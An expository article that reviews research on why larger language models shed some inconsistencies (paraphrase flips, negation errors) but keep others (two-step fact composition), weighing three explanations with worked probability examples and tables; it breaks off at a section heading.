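# Why scale removed some language model inconsistencies and left others

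## Inconsistency, scale and the three explanations

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. People word their questions to these models in many ways, and researchers keep finding pairs of questions that should get the same answer but don't. As developers built bigger models, some of these failures faded, others stayed, and a few got worse before they got better. The three main explanations for the difference concern what training rewards, how a model stores what it has learned, and the human text it learned from.

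A language model is inconsistent when it gives conflicting answers to two inputs whose answers should agree or be logically linked. Researchers have no agreed definition, and *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) found that they tend to invent one that fits their own work or give none. The survey sorts the common kinds of consistency. A model should give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and the same verdict on two wordings with one meaning. If it accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z, it should accept that X implies Z. Outside formal logic, moral consistency means holding values that do not contradict each other across situations.

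*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) defines consistency formally. Under a consistency rule, if some inputs stand in a relation P, their true answers stand in a relation Q. A model is consistent with the rule if its outputs satisfy Q whenever its inputs satisfy P. In the paper's example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The check can detect this error even when nobody knows the right answer, though the violation alone doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

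The questions "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Australia's capital city Canberra?" have the same correct answer. A model that answers no to both is consistent but wrong twice, while a model that answers yes to one and no to the other is inconsistent but wrong only once. So on factual yes/no questions, every inconsistency includes an error, but many errors produce no inconsistency.

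In a moral pair, by contrast, a consistent preference can require different answers to the two questions. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a badly injured deer and a friend who could put it down. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether you will have the friend euthanize the deer. In the other, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the question is whether you will stop it. Answering yes then no favours euthanasia both times, and no then yes favours sparing the deer both times. Answering no to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues classify as omission bias. Answering yes to both reverses those outcomes and is classified as action bias. Sorting the answers this way doesn't require deciding whether the deer should die. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on moral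 self-consistency, similarly separates whether an agent applies one ethical framework coherently from which framework it should adopt.

Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than allowing one might say no to both deer questions on principle, because they would neither order the killing nor interfere with it. So whether the two questions should get matching verdicts is partly a moral question, which is not true of the Canberra pair.

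### What changes when a model grows

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters (numerical weights) to reduce a loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. The loss scores each prediction separately and has no term that compares the model's answers to different questions. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

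Post-training comes afterwards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family's development at the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, followed by shorter stages of base training. They then made two kinds of assistant from it, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks, many with checkable results. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version first writes intermediate text, called "thinking". The boundary between base model and assistant is blurry, though, because a 100-billion-token middle stage of base training deliberately included instructions and thinking traces.

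Scale means more parameters, more training text and more compute. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) calls a model larger if it had more training compute, whether from extra parameters or extra data. This shorthand is reasonable, but it leaves out post-training and thinking before answering, and successive commercial models usually differ in all of these at once. When a new model contradicts itself less than last year's, the cause might be size, better data, a new round of post-training or thinking before answering. Outsiders often cannot even check the size. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earn no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, including size.

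Comparing sizes within one model family is better. *Pythia* (2023) offers one of the best-controlled comparisons, because its models span several orders of magnitude in size but share an architecture and saw their training data in a consistent order. Most families are less controlled. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six standard models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each of which can answer with or without thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when thinking is off, the software inserts an empty thinking block and the model answers straight after it. Researchers can therefore vary thinking while holding the model fixed. But the models up to 14 billion parameters learned both modes by distillation, which is training on the outputs of the family's largest models. The 32-billion model went through the full post-training itself,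 so a step from 14 to 32 billion changes more than size.

Comparisons across generations are even worse evidence of what size does. The Qwen Team found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performed about as well as the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter one. Comparing the two by parameter count alone would suggest that size has no effect.

### Shapes of a trend

As the models in a family get larger, their performance on a test for one kind of failure may improve steadily, stay flat, get worse (inverse scaling), or get worse and then recover (U-shaped scaling). A plot of failure rate would show U-shaped scaling as a hump.

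McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for examples of inverse scaling and awarded prizes to 11 tasks. Most of these measure accuracy on single questions rather than contradictions between paired ones, but the shapes of their scaling trends apply to contradictions too. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, became U-shaped on six and improved steadily on one. They guessed, but did not test, that the U shape arises because each task contains an easier distractor task. In this explanation, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium models do the distractor and score worse, and large models ignore it. Trends can also reverse for the worse, as on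 one contest task where performance improved with size and later declined.

Smooth trends may not even be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). The rest were inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless or prone to sudden jumps. Some trends also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on a commonsense quiz rose and fell in one set of experiments, but showed a clean upward trend in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. A single flat or falling curve is therefore weak evidence about how larger models will perform.

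Scale has *removed* an inconsistency if its rate falls as models grow and ends up near zero in the largest models when they answer directly. The inconsistency has *persisted* if the largest models still show it often, however the rate changed at smaller sizes. A U-shaped curve doesn't guarantee removal. Wei and colleagues note that on many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model did little or no better than the smallest.

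Failures that disappear only with thinking are hard to classify. One contest task, Modus Tollens, asks the model to infer that P is false, given "if P then Q" and that Q is false. When Wei and colleagues included a single example with written-out reasoning in the prompt, models of every size they tested scored close to 100%, so the improvement did not depend on size. On several other tasks, the step-by-step prompt helped models with 8 billion parameters or more but not the 1-billion one, so scale may help indirectly, by making a model able to use its own thinking. It seems best to count such failures separately, as removed by thinking, because scale alone did not make the direct answers reliable.

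### How accuracy produces consistency

Some of the fall in inconsistency needs no special explanation, because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question in two phrasings, is right with probability p each time, and makes its errors independently. It contradicts itself when exactly one answer is right, and the chance of that is

2p(1 − p).

At 90% accuracy, this gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the model contradicts itself on 18% of pairs. At 99%, it does so on about 2%. The rate falls in this calculation only because the model gets more questions right, since the calculation doesn't assume that the model checks one answer against the other.

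Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that lacks a fact will probably be wrong in both phrasings, which lowers the contradiction rate. If every error occurs in both phrasings, a 90% accurate model never contradicts itself. If errors never coincide, it contradicts itself on 20% of pairs, which is the maximum. At 99% accuracy the maximum is 2%. A highly accurate model must therefore be mostly consistent, however its errors are distributed, while models at 90% accuracy can still differ a lot in how often they contradict themselves.

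*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) points out that consistency cannot exceed one minus the difference in accuracy between two forms of a question. A model that is 95% accurate on one phrasing and 80% accurate on another must give inconsistent answers on at least 15% of pairs.

The same arithmetic is familiar from vision research. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare people with image-recognition networks. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree by chance, both right or both wrong, with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two observers at 95% that is already 0.905, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out, and its conclusion is that raw overlap mostly restates accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

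κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when errors fall independently and 1 when the observers are always right or wrong together. With two phrasings as the observers, kappa shows whether a model has become steadier or only more accurate. For example, a small model might be 90% accurate and contradict itself on 6% of pairs, while a large one is 99% accurate and contradicts itself on 1%. The contradiction rate falls by a factor of six, but kappa also falls, from about 0.67 to about 0.49, so relative to its accuracy the large model's answers depend more on the phrasing.

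Average accuracy can also hide instability completely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One small Qwen3 model scored 16.9% on the original wordings and 16.9% again when each question was assigned the model's most frequent grade across rewordings. The two grades differed on 23% of the questions, but gains and losses in correct answers cancelled out.

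A model can also easily be consistent without being accurate. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Four of the weakest had identical scores on all six, each close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most likely, each of these models picks the same option number every time, in which case rewording a question would not change its answer. A model that says no to everything would never contradict itself on pairs like the Canberra one, but would do so on every pair like the deer one.

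Contested value questions have no p because they have no agreed answer. If q is the chance that a model favours euthanizing the deer in a given version, and the versions are independent, the contradiction rate is still 2q(1 − q). Learning more about Australia pushes p towards 1, but nothing comparable pushes q towards 0 or 1. A model at q = 0.5 contradicts itself half the time, however much geography it knows. If larger models do become more consistent on such questions, the cause must be something other than agreement with a known answer.

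### Three explanations

The **training-signal explanation** is that scale removes an inconsistency only when the training loss directly penalises it. Contradictions that make a model worse at predicting its training text should shrink as models grow, while the others should stay at roughly the same level across model sizes until post-training penalises them.

Under the **surface-versus-storage explanation**, scale removes failures caused by shallow word statistics, such as answering a question containing "not" as if the word were absent, but leaves those caused by storing facts in only one direction. Negation errors should therefore fade as models grow, while the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot produce A when asked about B, should persist at any size.

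According to the **imitation explanation**, scale preserves inconsistencies in the human text a model learns to predict, because a better predictor copies them more faithfully. Contradictions common among people, possibly including moral judgments that shift with the framing, should persist or even grow in larger base models, while those that people rarely make should fade.

The training-signal and imitation explanations both predict that an inconsistency common in human writing will last, because next-token training does not penalise it. Their predictions differ for failures that people rarely commit and that training never penalises. These should persist if the training-signal explanation is right and fade if the imitation explanation is right.

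## Training signal, paraphrase and two-step questions

The training-signal explanation starts from how the loss adds up. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the loss is

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text says that Canberra is Australia's capital in two wordings, one of which occurs 1,000 times and the other 10 times. If the model gives "Canberra" probability p₁ after the common wording and p₂ after the rare one, this fact contributes

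−1000 log p₁ − 10 log p₂

to the total loss. Both terms shrink as the model puts more probability on "Canberra". The two answers end up agreeing because each of them ends up right.

The same sum suggests why size would matter. With natural logarithms, raising p₂ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 6, while raising p₁ from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers it by about 10. A small model with little capacity to spare therefore gains more by polishing the common wording than by learning the rare one. A larger model can do both, and a larger body of text contains more copies of the rare wording. (The example exaggerates, since the two wordings share most of the model's parameters and learning one usually helps with the other.)

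Agreement between paraphrases is only a by-product of training, though, and it depends on the training text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. For example, 99% of passages with one wording might name Canberra, while 90% of passages with another name Canberra and the rest name Sydney. The best possible predictor would then give Canberra a lower probability after the second wording, and more scale won't remove that difference.

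A model can learn two facts without being trained to combine them to answer a two-step question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The training text states that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, and the loss has separate terms for each fact. But if no passage leads from the song to Ono without naming Lennon in between, the loss has no term for the two-step answer, however many parameters the model has. The model could then predict both facts perfectly and not be penalised for failing to combine them. Other training updates will still change its answer to the two-step question, because all its answers depend on the same parameters, but none of those updates favours Ono in particular.

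Writing out the reasoning before answering should help with two-step questions even if scale doesn't. Once a model has written "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon, whose spouse is", predicting the next word takes one step, of a kind the training text covers. If this explanation is right, then in models that answer directly, paraphrase contradictions should fade with size, but failures to combine separately learned facts should not.

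### Paraphrase

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed that the pretrained models of the time often answered reworded factual queries inconsistently. A 2026 experiment by Faghih and colleagues, who cite that work, is a better test of scale because it covers all six Qwen3 sizes, each with and without thinking.

They took questions from four benchmarks, had GPT-4.1-mini reword them, and discarded rewordings that were nearly identical to the original or failed automatic checks for equal meaning. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. The models answered without random sampling. The mismatch rate below is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings. GSM8K contains school maths problems, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and SimpleQA contains obscure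 factual questions.

| Qwen3 size | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, thinking | SimpleQA | SimpleQA, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17.7% | 21.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 11.4% | 23.1% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4B | 5.7% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8B | 4.8% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14B | 3.3% | 11.7% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32B | 4.1% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

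With thinking turned off, the rates in the maths and misconception columns broadly fall with model size, as predicted. The SimpleQA rate starts low only because the smallest model declines to answer 90% of the questions, and repeated refusals count as consistent. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, it falls too, but slowly. No rate reaches zero, even for GPT-4.1, a stronger commercial model, which had rates of 3% on GSM8K, 9% on TruthfulQA and 14% on SimpleQA. By the standard set earlier, scale has reduced paraphrase inconsistency in these models without removing it.

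Cohen's kappa, computed from the published accuracies and mismatch rates, gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in mismatches comes from higher accuracy alone. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell by a factor of four from the smallest model to the largest, but kappa rose only from about 0.63 to 0.67, so nearly all of the improvement comes from getting more problems right. On TruthfulQA, kappa rose from about 0.63 to 0.74, so the larger models are also somewhat more consistent than their accuracy alone would make them. The majority grade includes the original wording, which inflates every kappa value, so only the comparison between model sizes means much. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the training-signal explanation.

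SimpleQA also fits, at least loosely. Its facts are obscure, so the training text presumably states each of them rarely and in few wordings. The 32-billion-parameter model answers only about 4% of the questions correctly, and most of its flips are between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. Thinking makes those flips more common from 8 billion parameters upwards, but it makes TruthfulQA answers steadier at every size. The thinking rows cover fewer questions (840 against 1,024 for the largest model on SimpleQA), so the results with and without thinking are not for exactly the same set.

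Some flips might have nothing to do with wording, because models can give different answers when the same prompt is run twice. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested this with four models and three benchmarks. They put each question in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers per wording. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, answers to two different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, correctness differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of SimpleQA right, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong.

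In the same study, larger models sometimes answered fewer wordings of a question correctly than smaller ones did. On GSM8K, an average step up in model size raised the share of wordings answered correctly for 24% of the questions and lowered it for 5%. Thinking also had mixed effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, switching it on lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy by only 3 points on average, but it lowered the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points.

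### Why one study found no effect of phrasing

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers questioned 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each question came in two phrasings, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more natural. They found no significant effect of phrasing across 104 statistical tests.

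But those tests compared the overall distribution of scores under the two phrasings, where gains and losses can cancel out. Let b be the share of questions that go from right to wrong when reworded, and c the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is c − b, while the flip rate is b + c. For the smallest Qwen3 model on GSM8K, the figures from Faghih and colleagues give b ≈ 10.0% and c ≈ 7.7%. Its accuracy drops by 2.3 points, but 17.7% of its grades change.

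In other studies too, rewording often turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that the model Phi-4 solved a problem about the total thickness of four books, but replied that it did not have enough information when the problem was restructured in a way that left the answer unchanged. The paper counts changes from wrong to right as well as changes from right to wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing questions about pathology slides caused no detectable change in accuracy in any of four systems, although 8–23% of the items changed answer.

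So the two sets of results are compatible. Calderon and colleagues found that neither phrasing is better on average, but that average does not determine how often the answer about a particular fact changes with the phrasing.

If every wording needed its own training signal, models should have done better on the phrasing close to Wikipedia, since the training text very likely contained those sentences, but they did not do detectably better. What a model learns from one wording must carry over well to others, so the strict version of the explanation, in which training has to reward each wording separately, looks wrong for paraphrase. A looser version, in which training on some wordings is enough for most of the rest, still fits the result. It is harder to refute, though, because it needs an account of when learning carries over.

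### The compositionality gap

Carrying over seems to fail on two-step questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the compositionality gap, the share of two-step questions a model misses even though it answers both single steps correctly. The models saw ten worked examples before answering immediately, and the size comparison used 100 examples from each of four tasks: finding the capital of the country a park is in, finding the birth year of a book's author, translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number before doubling it.

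In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the Llama gap did not improve between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps than models of the same generation that don't. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, although OpenAI's two models may differ in many other ways. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not reflect the current state of the art.

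The gap is large, and the flattening fits the explanation. But a drop from 72% to 39% is still big, and a failure that training never penalises shouldn't have become less common at all.

This could be because larger models are better at combining facts, or because they have seen more of the answers. Many web pages mention a national park together with its country's capital, so a model could learn that link without working out the country. Khandelwal and Pavlick found some support for such direct routes when they decoded the internal states of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The English antonym showed up in the middle layers when the model correctly gave the Spanish for a word's antonym, but the director usually did not show up when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. Still, the lack of a readable intermediate step does not prove that the model memorised the answer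 from text.

The gap also depends on what counts as knowing the single steps. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a failed combination against a model only if it had correctly answered several paraphrases of the question about each single fact. This requirement excluded 15–44% of the cases that would have passed the usual check. Some apparent failures to combine facts are therefore paraphrase failures, in which the model gives a fact when asked one way but not in the form that the longer question needs.

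### Facts that never met in training

Invented facts avoid the problem of memorised answers. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts, each in 30 paraphrases. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, to give the models examples of combining facts. The test used the other 243 chains.

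The models had learned the single facts and could mostly combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they answered directly. For the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the correct city was about the same as the loss on a random city from the test set. The researchers tried to fix this by making the model store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and by adding a training penalty that pushed it to represent the intermediate person, but neither method worked.

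This result strongly supports the training-signal explanation. The models did succeed on two-step questions when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after training on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

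The last result conflicts with the strict version of the explanation, which implies that the model should have failed. Kevin is fictional, so no passage links Kevin to Python's creator, and the training loss had no term for that answer.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on abstract facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of them inside two-step questions as well. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared inside other two-step questions during training, even if the first fact had not. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model never learned to use it in two-step questions, however long training went on.

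One explanation is that when a model learns a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into a word. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate entity, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. They can do this only if training has made them do it before.

On this account, Kevin's question works because the second fact, that Guido van Rossum created Python, appears in many roundabout descriptions in real text, whereas the invented birthplaces in the marriage chains had never appeared in such descriptions. This is an inference, since nobody has counted these descriptions in those models' training data, but it would explain both results.

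In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled the exposure. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birthday, a university, a friend and other attributes, and split them into two groups. They trained the model on simple biographies of everyone, but included text that combined facts ("the birthday of X's friend") only for the first group. Friends were always in the same group, so no fact about the second group appeared as the second step of a combination.

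The researchers then taught the model to answer two-step questions about some members of the first group and tested it on the remaining members and on the second group. Accuracy on the remaining members reached 76% in the best condition. Accuracy on the second group was 1–2% in every condition, which is chance, even though the model could answer 97% of single questions about that group in the baseline. Enlarging the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters left the second group's score at 1%.

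Combined text helped when it left out the intermediate person, but text that named that person did not help on its own, and accuracy stayed at 2%. This fits the training-signal explanation especially well. When the text gives the friend's name, predicting the birthday takes only one step, so the loss does not reward the model for working out the friend's name internally.

The scale test is weaker than it looks because its models span only about a sixfold range in size, and the largest is tiny compared with the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Karmim and colleagues reply that adding parameters cannot supply a missing training signal, but that is the claim being tested.

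If exposure is what counts, more text might solve the problem by supplying more combinations, but the amount needed grows quickly with each added step. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fictional world with 20 kinds of relation, such as teacher or instructor. About 20,000 two-step questions were enough for near-perfect accuracy on new ones. Three-step questions needed ten times as many, and four-step questions a hundred times as many. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the models could learn the four-step task from the original 20,000. So the growth comes mostly from the number of possible combinations of relations, which multiplies by 20 with every step. Ordinary text is unlikely to supply enough combinations as the number of steps increases.

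Post-training can also supply a training signal. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about dates that required combining several facts. Failures on four-fact questions fell by 45–62 points, while the model's knowledge of the individual facts changed by only 1–3 points. The improvement carried over only weakly to question lengths the model had not been trained on. As the explanation predicts, the failure shrank mostly where training penalised it.

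The paper's comparison between existing models is less convincing. Three models were about equally accurate on the single facts but failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of two-fact questions. The paper attributes the best result, from Qwen3 8B, to reinforcement learning with checked answers. But the Qwen Team trained that model by distillation from larger ones. Each percentage is also based on 25 questions or fewer.

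The strongest evidence that training signal alone doesn't explain the failure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fixed it in two ways without adding two-step training examples for the affected facts. In one, they gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. In the other, they changed the architecture so that the model ran the same layers twice and could reuse the ones that look up facts on the second pass. The looped model handled every type of two-step question, including those where the second fact had only appeared alone in training. Since the training text was the same, a missing signal can't be the whole cause. It would be more accurate to say that a standard transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all these models, needs training examples that use a fact in the second position because its layers cannot otherwise retrieve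 what they stored.

### Measuring the signal in advance

A more general weakness of the training-signal explanation is that a signal is easy to find after the fact. A defender can say that the text must have penalised any failure that fades with scale, and that the signal must have been missing for any that persists. The example of Kevin's programming language shows how tempting this is, because the roundabout descriptions of Python's creator were added to the explanation only after the model had got the answer right.

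To avoid this, researchers have to measure the signal before looking at the model's answers. Popularity is the easiest proxy to measure. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used a research paper's citation count to estimate how often it appears in text, and found that models invent authors less often for highly cited papers. In a check on about 1,000 papers with DeepSeek-R1, this held under three prompt wordings. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views in a similar way. But a famous paper appears in text more often than an obscure one, and also in more wordings and alongside more related facts, so popularity can't show which of these differences explains the result.

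Counting in the training text itself would be better, and is possible for open model families such as Pythia and Olmo, whose developers have released their data. For paraphrase, the relevant count is how often each wording of a fact occurs. For two-step questions, at least two counts are relevant. The first is the number of passages that link the starting point to the final answer, such as a song to the singer's spouse. The second is the number of passages that use the second fact through a description, such as "the singer's spouse", without naming the singer. The results on invented facts suggest that the second count matters even when the first is zero.

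Researchers would have to set the matching rules beforehand, because deciding later which passages are "similar enough" would bring the circularity back. They would also need to include post-training data, since a count of web pages would miss the outputs from another model that a distilled model learned from.

Karmim and colleagues compared people who appeared in combined text with people who never did, which gives only two levels. A stronger experiment would make different facts appear 0, 1, 10 or 100 times in combined text and train models of several sizes on the result. If the explanation is right, larger models may need fewer appearances, but they should not get better at combining facts that never appeared in combined text. If larger models of the same architecture did get better at this, the explanation would be wrong about two-step questions, and the fall in Llama's gap from 72% to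 39% would look less like the result of memorised answers and more like a real effect of scale.

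## Shallow word statistics and the decline of negation errors

Negation is a simpler test than two-step questions, because a model can fail it just by relying on which words often occur together. According to the surface-versus-storage explanation, small models answer largely from such associations. Text about birds often mentions flying, so a small model predicts "fly" after "Birds can" and also after "Birds cannot". Larger models have the same associations but also learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, and that knowledge overrides the associations.

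The bird example comes from *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), which turned factual statements into fill-in-the-blank questions and inserted "not" into each. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters that predicts missing words, completed both bird sentences with "fly" and was slightly more confident after "cannot". Its top answer stayed the same after negation in 0.3–54% of cases, depending on the set of statements. For a version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was as high as 89%.

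These errors looked like word association. With a stray word in front of the question ("Talk? Birds can"), BERT-large answered "talk". On five of the eight question sets, stray words that the model already ranked as fairly likely answers caused it to miss more than 60% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text. However, *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites estimates that about 9% of Wikipedia sentences and more than 28% of sentences in books contain negation. The negation of a particular fact is much rarer, since few people write that Ferrari does not own Lexus. If a model predicts from the most similar sentence in its training text, that sentence will usually be the positive one.

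### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues' contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, drew 99 submissions. All 11 winners received third prizes because no task met the criteria for a higher one. The organisers ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that entrants had not tailored them to one model family. They also paid people to answer samples of the questions, and these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

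The organisers proposed four causes of inverse scaling. On four tasks, memorised text seems to outweigh the instructions. Memo Trap, for instance, asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and larger models are more likely to write "fonder". On two tasks, the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. One task may reflect a reasoning mistake that models copy from people. The other four, including the negation task, contain an easier distractor task.

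The negation task, NeQA, adds "not" after "is" in multiple-choice questions. In a typical item, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The distractor task is to answer the original question, where the correct answer is "dog". Small models scored close to 50%, and many model families fell below that once training compute passed roughly 10²² operations.

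When Wei and colleagues ran the contest tasks on PaLM, NeQA was one of the six on which performance became U-shaped, but its recovery was slight. They caution that even the best NeQA score was near chance, and McKenzie and colleagues add that the larger PaLM models still did worse on it than the small ones. The PaLM results show that the decline can stop, but not that scale fixes negation errors.

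Adding one solved example to the prompt made the trends U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where performance had still been getting worse with model size. This supports the distractor account, because an example shows the model which of the two tasks to do. On NeQA, though, the largest model was not clearly better than the smallest until the example included written-out reasoning.

### How accuracy can fall before it rises

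Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain the shape of the NeQA trend by splitting the task into two skills. Let a be the probability that a model answers the original question correctly, and n the probability that it reverses its answer when the question contains "not". With two options, there are two ways to get the negated question right. The model can know the original answer and reverse it, or it can get the original wrong and fail to reverse it. If the two skills are independent,

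accuracy = an + (1 − a)(1 − n).

Three made-up models show what happens as both skills improve:

| Model | a | n | Accuracy on negated questions | Same answer to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 5% |

Accuracy is U-shaped even though neither skill ever gets worse. The formula can also be written as

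accuracy − ½ = ½(2a − 1)(2n − 1),

which shows that a model with a above ½ beats chance only if n is also above ½. Below that point, knowing more makes the score worse. With n fixed at 0.1, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy from 0.42 to 0.18.

The last column of the table matters more for consistency. A model contradicts itself when it gives the same answer to a question and its negation, which happens with probability 1 − n, whatever a is. In the example, contradictions become rarer at every step, even while accuracy is falling. But this depends on how the small model fails. If it guesses independently on every question, its n is 0.5 and it contradicts itself on half the pairs. Its accuracy would still be 0.50, but the medium model would be more inconsistent. McKenzie and colleagues think that small models cannot handle the question format and answer almost at random, which is closer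 to independent guessing. We therefore cannot tell from the NeQA accuracy curve alone whether contradictions rose or fell.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the two skills separately in OpenAI's models, testing how often each model answered the original questions correctly and how often it could tell a negated question from an original one. They convert the second score, t, into n with the formula n = 2t − 1. The last column below applies this formula to their published scores. The "Text" models are versions of GPT-3 trained further after the base stage.

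| Model | Original questions | Telling negated from original | Negated questions | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 47% | 50% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 76% | 53% | 33% | 27% |
| Text davinci | 88% | 51% | 31% | 14% |
| Text davinci v2 | 94% | 95% | 56% | 85% |
| Text davinci v3 | 95% | 99% | 71% | 93% |

(GPT-3 curie is missing because it scored 22% on telling the questions apart, which would make n negative.)

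The formula roughly matches the dip but predicts a much stronger recovery than the models achieved. Zhang and colleagues say they meant it to explain the shapes of trends, not to predict scores. The mismatch is still informative, because the last two models could almost always recognise a negated question but often failed to use that information when answering.

The table also gives reason to doubt that size caused the recovery. The score rose from 31% to 71% across successive releases of davinci, which differ in their training. The first of these releases scored 89% when the prompt included examples with written-out reasoning. By the earlier standard, then, thinking removed much of the failure before direct answers became reliable.

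### Inside the models

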